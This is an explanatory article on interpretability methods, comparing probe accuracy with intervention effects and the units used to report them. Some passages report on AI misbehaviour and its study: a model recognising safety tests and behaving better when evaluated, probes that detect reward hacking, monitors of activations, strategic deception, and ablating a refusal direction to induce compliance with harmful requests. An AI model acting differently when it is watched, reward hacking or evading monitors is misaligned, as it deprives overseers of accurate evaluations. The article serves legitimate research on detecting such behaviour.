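# Measuring interpretability findings by their effect on the task instead of by probe accuracy

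## Probes, interventions and units of measurement

Interpretability, a branch of machine learning, studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work looks for concepts in the network's internal numbers. Concepts are properties of the input or the situation, such as the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. A standard tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from those numbers. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present and readable, but does not show whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers change the internal numbers and measure how the network's output changes. They can report the change in a unit that already scores the task, such as questions answered correctly, money wagered or the value of a chess position.

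A hypothetical example shows how probe accuracy can differ from a concept's effect on the task. Suppose a language model reads product reviews and predicts how many stars out of five each customer gave, with 80% accuracy. A researcher trains two probes on the same layer of the model. One predicts whether a review is favorable, the other whether it was written in the past tense, and each is right on 95% of new reviews. The researcher then deletes each concept from the layer separately and reruns the model. Deleting favorability lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, a loss of 20 percentage points, while deleting tense leaves it at 80%. Probe accuracy is the same for both concepts, even though only favorability affects the model's performance on this task.

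### Activations, logits and loss

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position.

Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

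h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the sum after attention's output is added. The running sum is called the residual stream. Layers pass information through this stream, so subtracting something from it at layer 12 changes the input of every later layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to produce one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or log odds. If "yes" has a logit of 3 and "no" has a logit of 1, "yes" is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as "no".

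Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text, and its unit is the nat. The loss is 0 nats for a token given probability 1, 0.69 for probability ½, and 2.3 for probability 1/10. The loss delta is the change in the average loss caused by an intervention.

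### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels for the concept, runs them through the network and saves the activations at a chosen layer and position. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the saved activations, while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation and training adjusts W and b to minimize the probe's own prediction loss on the labels. With two classes this comes down to one direction in activation space and a threshold: the probe answers "yes" when the activation lies far enough along the direction.

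Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers taking readings at many places at once. They trained one at each of a series of points in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict the object in the picture. The probe's validation error fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last point, with only one small increase along the way. These probes predicted the same labels as the network itself. Most later probing work used labels that the network had never had to produce, and in that work probe scores are much less closely related to the network's performance on its task.

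Researchers score a probe on held-out data, which are examples not used in its training. Accuracy is the share of those examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class dominates. If 95% of the statements in a test set are true, a probe that always answers "true" scores 95% even though it can't tell true statements from false ones. The usual alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, regardless of the mix of classes or the threshold. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, warn that a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 shows that two groups are better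 separated, but not what happens to a patient or to a language model's answers.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which held-out examples it is tested on. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests on the small open model Gemma 3 4B scored 99.6% on held-out data from the same source as its training data. On HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, it scored 29.5%. This large gap suggests that the probe had learned the wording of one dataset rather than harmfulness in general.

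### From probing to intervening

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the internal states of a translation system to see how much syntax it had learned without being taught any. Between 2016 and 2019, probing produced what Barez and colleagues call a rich catalogue of information present in activations.

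Many of these studies assumed that a network uses what a probe can find. Belinkov shows the gap in that reasoning with simple notation. An original model f maps an input x to an output y, and a probe g maps the activations of f to a property z. Each has its own dataset and its own performance score. Researchers train f first and then use it only to generate activations for g, so the probe's score does not show how f performs its task.

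The remedy was to alter the activations and measure the score of f again. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used the gradients of a subject-verb agreement probe to adjust a language model's activations. Performance barely changed on ordinary text but improved on sentences that test agreement, and they concluded that probes can find features that the model uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) instead removed properties such as part of speech, a method known as amnesic probing. They found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily cause a large drop in language-modeling performance. The two findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions because a causal effect is always specific to an intervention and a set of examples. The first team strengthened one concept and the second erased several, and the first team's results depended heavily on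 which sentences it scored.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the language of causal inference to distinguish probes from interventions. A probe estimates an association, while an intervention estimates how much a chosen output metric changes when someone perturbs the activation. Their example is refusal, in which a chatbot declines harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, the researcher can claim that refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both those activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. That result does not show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or guarantee the same effect on new kinds of prompts.

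### Ways of changing an activation

Ablation means removing a direction, feature or component from the activations and then continuing the forward pass. To ablate a single direction w, researchers subtract the part of the activation h that lies along it: h̃ = h − (h·w / w·w) w. To ablate a whole component, they often set its output to zero or to its average over many inputs.

Activation patching means replacing an activation from one input with the activation from another. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is", swap in an activation saved from "The capital of Italy is" at one layer and position, and then run the rest of the model. If the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome, the copied activation carried information that the model used to choose its answer.

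Steering means adding a chosen vector v to the activations h while the model runs: h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is often the average activation on inputs with a concept minus the average on inputs without it, but it can also be a probe's weight vector.

All three interventions need something to remove, copy or add. A probe can supply a direction for this, and so can a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called an SAE feature. Researchers don't have to name the concepts beforehand. Instead, they or an automated pipeline infer what a feature stands for from the texts on which it is active. The resulting label is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by, for example, ablating or steering the feature.

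### Task-native units

Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention as M(original output) − M(output after the intervention), where M is any procedure that turns the model's output into a single number. The formula leaves M open, and with it the unit of the result. A task-native unit is a unit in which the model's task is already scored, independently of any study of its internals. The phrase is a description and not an established technical term. Some examples, with invented effects:

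| Task | Unit | What an effect could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | percentage points of correct answers | 80% correct falls to 60% |
| Predicting text | nats of loss | average loss rises by 0.05 nats |
| Placing a bet | francs wagered | the wager rises by 40 francs |
| Rating a review | stars | the predicted rating falls by half a star |
| Evaluating a chess position | pawns | White's advantage shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4 |

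Effects measured in such units can be compared with a baseline. In the product review example, random guessing among five ratings would be right about 20% of the time. The model beat that by 60 points, and deleting one concept removed a third of that advantage. Probe accuracy does not allow a comparable calculation. However, these task units are not interchangeable, because the same intervention can look large in one and negligible in another.

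Measuring findings by their effect on the task predates the current methods. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), a study of text classifiers, includes a measure called Delta of Expected Loss. It is the change in the classifier's average loss when a concept in each sentence is replaced with meaningless dummy characters. A large increase meant that the classifier needed the concept. This method edits the input rather than the activations, but it still measures the effect in the units of the task.

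In a more recent example, Walsh and Barkett (2026, *Representation Without Control*) studied whether language models, like people, take different risks after a "paper" loss, one that is still open, than after a settled one. They had Gemma 3 4B read short scenarios and name a wager between 1 and 1000 Swiss francs. They used 756 matched pairs of prompts to compute a direction at layer 18 that separated settled from open outcomes, and it also separated them in new prompts. Then they steered along this direction at several strengths. The median change in the wager was zero francs at every strength. The mean rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered toward "settled" or toward "open", which is evidence against the direction controlling betting.

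Measuring a correlation in francs does not make it causal, as the same study shows. Before any steering, prompts that lay one standard deviation further along the direction drew wagers about 84 francs higher. Once Walsh and Barkett accounted for differences between the prompts, such as the kind of scenario and the amount at stake, the difference shrank to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. The steering result covers only one direction at one layer of a small model. Only about three quarters of the 648 test prompts gave a valid pair of wagers to compare, partly because steering sometimes disrupted the answer format.

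## What probe accuracy measures and when it is enough

Researchers often move from "a probe can predict this concept" to "the model uses this concept". The step needs four further claims:

- The probe gets its answers from the activations, and has not simply memorized them during training.
- The information it picks up is about the concept, not about something that usually accompanies the concept.
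- Later layers of the network use that information.
- Their use of it changes the output enough to matter to the task.

Held-out accuracy is some evidence against memorization and weak evidence about what the information is. It is no evidence at all about use.

### A concept the network stores but does not use

A network whose activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, is enough to show the gap. Suppose a concept z is +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and the network copies z into both coordinates, so h₁ = h₂ = z. The network then computes the log odds of answering "true" as 3h₁ + 0h₂.

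Probes on h₁ and h₂ each score 100%. Deleting h₂ (setting it to zero) leaves the log odds at 3z, so every answer and every probability stays the same. Deleting h₁ brings the log odds to zero, so the network is guessing. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and its average loss rises from 0.05 to 0.69 nats. The probe on h₂ still scores 100% after this deletion, although the network can no longer do the task.

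If the output rule is instead 3h₁ + 0.01h₂, the network does use h₂, but deleting it only lowers the log odds of a true statement from 3.01 to 3. No answer changes, and the loss rises by about 0.0005 nats. The probe score is 100% whether a coordinate contributes nearly all of the log odds, almost none of them, or none.

Trained networks can carry information they don't need. In a transformer, for example, whatever an early layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) found that models trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors rather than from training on the task. The researchers also built synthetic tasks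 in which a property appeared in the data only as random noise, and probes still recovered it well above chance.

### Control tasks

Earlier work had focused on a different worry, that a probe with enough capacity might learn the labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

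Hewitt and Liang applied the test to ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real tags but also 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and barely lowered accuracy on real ones. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate than on the first (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both kinds of tags.

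That explanation also exposes a weakness of the method. If an activation encodes which word it came from, a high score on the control task partly reflects the activation and not only the probe's capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe based on prompting. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

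Researchers still use control tasks, but they design the labels around a shortcut they suspect, so the method doesn't help with shortcuts no one has thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

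### What an accurate probe responds to

A probe can pass a control task and still respond to the wrong attribute. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that AUROC cannot rule this out. Let T be the target concept and N a "nuisance", an attribute distinct from the target but possibly correlated with it. Both are 0 or 1. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + aN, with 0 < a < 1

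Under s₂, every input with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every input with T = 0 scores at most a, which is less than 1. So s₂ ranks all positives above all negatives, as s₁ does, and both have an AUROC of 1. But s₂ also changes when only N changes. With a = 0.9, changing the nuisance moves the score almost as far as changing the concept.

Klein then measured how closely real probes behave like s₂, using two frozen chat models (Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and four pairings of target and nuisance. In restaurant reviews (CEBaB), the target was the reviewer's sentiment about the service and the nuisance was sentiment about the food. In short biographies (BiasBios), the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. The other two pairings used Amazon reviews with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negation words such as "not" and "never" in one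 pairing, and first-person words such as "I" and "my" in the other.

For each pairing and model, Klein built 70 standard linear probes, using three fitting methods at seven depths with various settings. In the main condition, the training texts were sampled so that target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. To test a probe, Klein took a text edited so that only the nuisance changed, ran the model again and measured how far the probe's score moved. People had written the restaurant edits. A language model produced the others, for example by swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in a biography. The same model and one from the Qwen family then screened the edits, and Klein kept only those that passed both. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

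Nuisance sensitivity is the average shift in the score when the nuisance is edited, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means that editing the nuisance moved the score as far as changing the target class would. The table gives the range among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the most accurate probe, within a margin of 0.01.

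| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | service sentiment | food sentiment | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | negative sentiment | first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Amazon reviews | negative sentiment | negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

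Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. On the restaurant reviews, rewriting only the remarks about food could push some "service" probes most of the way to the opposite prediction. On the biographies, 65 of the Qwen probes had equivalent AUROC, but the most gender-sensitive of these was more than four times as sensitive as the least.

Probe accuracy did not reliably predict nuisance sensitivity. The rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting. Checking that a probe responds to its target did not help predict nuisance sensitivity either. The most accurate restaurant probes all responded fully when an edit changed the sentiment about service, regardless of how they responded when the sentiment about food changed.

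Most of the problem came from the probes' training data. In natural Amazon reviews, first-person words are about equally common in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is much more common in negative ones (64% against 30%). But when each nuisance feature was equally correlated with sentiment in the training sample, probes became more sensitive to first-person words than to negation. Training on samples without the correlation removed most of the systematic shift, though the probes' outputs on individual restaurant reviews still shifted in both directions.

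Klein also tested choosing the probe with the best AUROC on the development cases where target and nuisance disagree, rather than the best AUROC overall. Adding probes fitted after removing the nuisance directions from the activations helped further. With both steps, sensitivity on the Qwen biographies fell from 0.22 to 0.03, while AUROC dropped by 0.002. On the restaurant reviews, sensitivity fell only from 0.69 to 0.34. Both steps require labels for the nuisance, so they only work for a nuisance that someone has already identified.

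Some of the edits are imperfect. Only 86 of the 210 restaurant edits passed both judges, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong, usually because the opinion had become stronger or weaker. The larger limitation, which Klein states, is that these experiments edit the text and measure the probe's score, so they show what the score tracks in the text but not what the model does with the information. A probe with zero nuisance sensitivity could still depend on the unused coordinate h₂.

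### When detection is the task

Some jobs don't require the probe's direction to cause the behavior. A monitor, for example, checks a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm at signs of misuse or misbehavior. A direction that tracks a by-product of the behavior works just as well for this, as long as the by-product and the behavior keep occurring together.

Monitoring also has a task-native unit, the share of bad cases caught at a false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. AUROC is a poor substitute because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. For example, two monitors for harmful messages could both have an AUROC of 0.90. Monitor A ranks 80% of harmful messages above every harmless one and the other 20% randomly among the harmless ones. Monitor B ranks every harmful message above 90% of the harmless ones but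 below the other 10%. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful and the operator can tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate, or about 10,000 false alarms, monitor A catches about 802 harmful messages and monitor B catches none.

Developers of monitors report their results in these terms. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research roundup, describes work in which combining probes with separate classifiers reduced both the computation needed for monitoring and the error rate. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a good grade by exploiting flaws in the grading.

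Demand for these tools is growing because the usual way of monitoring models, reading their outputs and written reasoning, is becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward near-term safety work, including monitors that inspect activations directly.

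A probe used as a monitor doesn't need to find a causal direction, but it does need to distinguish its target from nuisance features. Klein also tested probes on online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. When the two were linked in 90% of the training examples, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on test data with the same correlation. But those probes also tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. A moderation filter based on such a probe would flag harmless comments about these groups and miss real abuse. The judges rejected most of the edits for this dataset, but the ranking result doesn't depend on them because it comes from labeled comments. A monitor can also fail when the data changes, as the probe for malicious requests did in *False Sense of Security*.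 Testing a monitor on data that resembles real traffic is more useful than running a causal experiment.

### The pragmatic case, and whether a classifier counts

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this way of thinking to the whole field. The company's interpretability team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal and proposed to measure progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a problem the researchers expect to matter later. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would persuade you that you had made progress on the later problem.

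Its main evidence is the team's experience with SAEs. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations at a given level of sparsity. Accuracy improved, but nobody could tell from a given error what an SAE would be useful for. Testing SAEs on concrete tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would work better on new kinds of data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

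The team's favorite example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The finding is in the unit the test already used, so anyone who cares about the test can see why it matters.

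The team acknowledges a well-known weakness of scoring by tasks, which is that people optimize for the score. A lie detector that only reacts to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field can't score understanding and intervention separately, because the one with a metric will crowd out the other. A reader in the forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries rarely come from people who could have explained the payoff in advance. The team answers the concern about optimizing for the score by arguing that a task can itself test understanding. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, ablating it should make a model comply with harmful requests. That seems right, though it helps most once somebody already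 has a hypothesis worth testing.

If the task is monitoring and a plain probe does it best, it is unclear whether interpretability deserves the credit. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in an online exchange with members of the DeepMind team that a probe should count as a "non-interp baseline" if you only use it as a classifier and don't use the direction it finds. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, however, describes probing as "a simple interpretability technique" in its summary of a 2024 post on catching models with hidden bad behavior.

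The label affects what people conclude from a comparison. When ordinary probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, a DeepMind researcher counted the result against SAEs. Marks thought it counted mostly against the need for interpretability on that task, since a standard classifier had been enough. He thinks much of the field's value lies in cases where no dataset can isolate what you want to detect. For example, a model might follow a rule like "say what is correct" or one like "say what the human believes is correct". If the two rules give the same answer on every labeled example, no probe trained on those labels can separate them. In Klein's terms, target and nuisance then agree 100% of the time, so there are no disagreeing cases to use for choosing a better probe.

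Marks uses the same biographies to illustrate what interpretability adds. Without any gender labels, people can inspect the SAE features a classifier relies on and remove those that look gender-related. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it looked. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. They disagree about how often developers will be unable to get the right data, and better probe scores won't settle that.

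Work on individual neurons partly supports both camps. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected single MLP neurons in open-weight models based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without using labeled examples. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labels. A trained classifier is therefore still normally the better monitor when labels are available. Without labels, which is roughly the situation Marks has in mind, a readable component can partly substitute for one.

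### Using a detector to suppress a behavior

Even if a detector uses a direction to predict accurately when a model is about to misbehave, its score does not support the causal claim that removing the direction will stop the misbehavior.

A direction can detect a behavior, and even steer it, without being what the model relies on. Suppose, for example, that refusal depends on one coordinate, the harmfulness of the request. In the training set, harmful requests also happen to be more formal, and formality is a second coordinate that doesn't affect refusal. If harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful requests average (1, 3), the difference between the class means is w = (1, 3), and projecting onto w separates the two classes well.

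Now take a harmful request in ordinary language, at (1, 0), and apply each intervention:

- Steering by −w gives (0, −3). The harmfulness is gone, so refusal stops.
- Ablating w subtracts only (0.1, 0.3) and leaves (0.9, −0.3). Nine tenths of the harmfulness remains, so the model probably still refuses.

A large enough push along a mostly irrelevant direction still changes the activation along the relevant one. Successful steering therefore shows only that the direction can change the behavior. Ablation is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

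Experiments from 2026 on refusal and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found this pattern in real models. For refusal in Gemma 2, a difference-of-means direction could detect and steer the behavior, but ablating it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while ablating a direction from logistic regression reduced refusal. For sycophancy in Llama 3, ablating the difference-of-means direction worked and ablating the logistic regression direction had no effect. The experiments covered only two behaviors and a handful of models, and a failed ablation can also mean that later layers rebuilt what was removed. Still, the reversal counts against any general rule for choosing between the methods. A participant in the online exchange with Marks had reported that directions from linear probes classify well but can't be used for steering or ablation, while differences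 of class means work for both. The sycophancy result fits that rule, but the refusal result contradicts it.

Larger comparisons also find that the best methods for detecting concepts differ from the best methods for steering. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark on two Gemma 2 models, scores the two tasks separately. Difference-in-means and similar methods were best at detection, while prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied suggest one reason. A neuron fires in response to a pattern in its input and then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and this vector need not point in the same direction as the input pattern. The input pattern makes the neuron useful as a detector, but Shone and Dunlap steered with the output vector, which worked about as well as trained methods.

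## Choosing the unit: accuracy, probability, log odds, loss or a domain score

How large an effect looks depends on how researchers reduce the model's output, often tens of thousands of logits, to a single number.

### One change in five units

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers and gives the right one probability p. Log odds, probability and loss then convert into each other:

log odds: ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p))

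probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

loss: −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−ℓ))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution before the intervention, P, with the distribution afterwards, Q, by summing P ln(P/Q) over all possible outputs. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer is the more probable one, that is, whether ℓ is above zero.

The table shows two interventions that each lower the log odds of the right answer by 1.

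| Unit | Model starts out confident | Model starts out nearly undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 3 → 2 | 0.5 → −0.5 |
| Probability | .953 → .881 | .622 → .378 |
| Added loss | 0.078 nats | 0.5 nats |
| KL divergence | 0.031 nats | 0.122 nats |
| Chosen answer | stays right | flips to wrong |

The two effects are equal in log odds, but the second is more than six times as large as the first when measured in loss. The first does not change accuracy.

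### Accuracy and flip rate

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the intervention changes the chosen answer. If an intervention on 100 questions makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 20%. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compares compressed language models with the originals, counts changes in both directions because users usually care about the answers and not their probabilities. Its version of the measure excludes switches from one wrong answer to another.

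Both measures miss changes that are too small to alter the model's answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) studies a model completing sentences with one of two names, only one of which is correct. The correct name's logit is higher by 3.5 on average, a gap that makes it about 33 times as probable as the other name. An intervention that removed 80% of that gap would still leave the correct name about twice as probable on a typical sentence, so the flip rate could be close to zero.

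The threshold also distorts comparisons between components. Suppose five components each add 0.5 to the log odds of the right answer, for a total of 2.5. Removing any one of them leaves 2, so accuracy doesn't change and none of them appears to matter. If something else in the model lowers the total to 0.3, removing any one of the five flips the answer, so each appears decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend continuous measures for finding which components contribute. They consider accuracy suitable for a final check, since people often want to know whether the model gets the question right.

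### Log odds, probability and raw logits

Log odds suit the way a transformer computes because, apart from a rescaling step, whatever a component adds to the residual stream directly raises or lowers the logits. A component can't directly add a fixed amount to a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the initial probability.

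Probability is especially insensitive near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how Llama 2 models avoid a word they have been told not to say, gives the example of an answer whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The change is less than one percentage point, and the loss falls by only 0.01 nats, but the answer's logit has to rise by 9.22. The paper also proves that adding c to one logit, with the others unchanged, raises that answer's log odds against all the others by exactly c.

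Researchers can make a change in log odds easier to read by exponentiating it, which gives the factor by which the odds change. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered a small Qwen model toward options that pay off later. A forced-choice score rose from 0.17 to 1.39, and since e^1.22 is about 3.4, they reported 3.4 times the odds of the long-term option. That factor raises the probability of a choice that starts at log odds of 0.17 from 54% to 80%, but it raises a 1% probability to only about 3%.

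A raw logit measures how strongly the model pushes one token up or down, while a logit difference measures whether it favors that token over a particular alternative. A component that raises the logits of all names equally has a large effect on the raw logit of "Mary" but none on the difference between "Mary" and "John". Raw logits also have an arbitrary zero, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

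Raw logits are still useful for finding components that push an answer down. After softmax, an answer that the model suppresses can look the same as one it simply doesn't promote, because both have probabilities near zero. Partly for this reason, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, used both logits and probabilities.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can improve even when a patch restores nothing. When researchers patch activations into a run on an altered prompt, the model often starts out confident in the wrong answer. Any damage that pushes its output toward uniform guessing lowers the wrong answer's logit, which improves the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

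### Loss and KL divergence

Loss compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, while KL divergence compares it with the model's prediction before the intervention. If an intervention helps the model, loss goes down but KL divergence still goes up, so KL divergence doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. Reversing the second intervention in the table, so that the log odds rise from −0.5 to 0.5, gives the same KL divergence of 0.122 nats.

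KL divergence covers every possible output, including those unrelated to the task. This helps researchers check whether an intervention had side effects, but it makes the measure less specific to a concept.

A derivation in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) shows that, for small interventions, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Halving a small steering vector roughly halves the change in log odds but cuts KL divergence to a quarter. Weak effects therefore look weaker in KL divergence than in log odds.

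KL divergence can be very small even when the probability of a rare output changes by a large factor. If a token's probability doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 and the other probabilities fall to compensate, its log probability rises by 0.69, but KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that KL divergence alone does not bound logit differences, because the outputs can be arbitrarily rare. Researchers studying a rare but dangerous output should measure that output directly.

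### Domain scores

A domain score assigns a value s(a) to each possible answer a, such as an amount of money or a number of stars. Researchers can report the value of the answer the model chooses, or the average Σ p(a)s(a), weighted by the model's probabilities. If the right answer in the earlier example wins 100 francs and the wrong one wins nothing, the average winnings fall by 7 francs in the first case and 24 in the second. The winnings from the chosen answer stay the same in the first case and fall by 100 francs in the second.

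In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model states its confidence in one of ten phrases. "Highly likely", for instance, stands for 80% to 90% and counts as 0.85. The paper measures the effect of patching in three ways: the logit of the original phrase minus the average logit of the other nine, the stated confidence itself, and how often the first token of the answer changes. If the model moves from "highly likely" to the next phrase down, the confidence score falls by about 0.1. If it moves to the bottom of the scale, the score falls by about 0.8. The change rate counts either move as one change.

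Equal changes in a domain score can mean different things at different points in its range. In chess, for example, the same gain in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) can change the chance of winning by different amounts, depending on how large the lead already is.

Log odds between two lettered answers are a poor substitute for the behavior that users see, because steering can affect multiple-choice answers and free writing differently. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested the same published steering directions on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Steering toward refusal had a large effect when the model chose between lettered answers and no clear effect when it wrote freely. For sycophancy, the result was reversed. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), however, the multiple-choice result for sycophancy carried over to free writing. The score for hallucination (made-up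 content) rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the researchers steered toward it or away from it.

### How the metric changes which components look important

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much conclusions from patching depend on the unit. One experiment revisited a claim that models recall facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". They ran GPT-2 XL on altered prompts, restored the original MLP outputs at different tokens and measured how far the right answer recovered. The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

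| How they altered the prompt | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When subjects are replaced, probability makes the last token look far more important than the middle ones, while logit difference makes it look only slightly more important. When noise is added instead, the two metrics rank the tokens differently.

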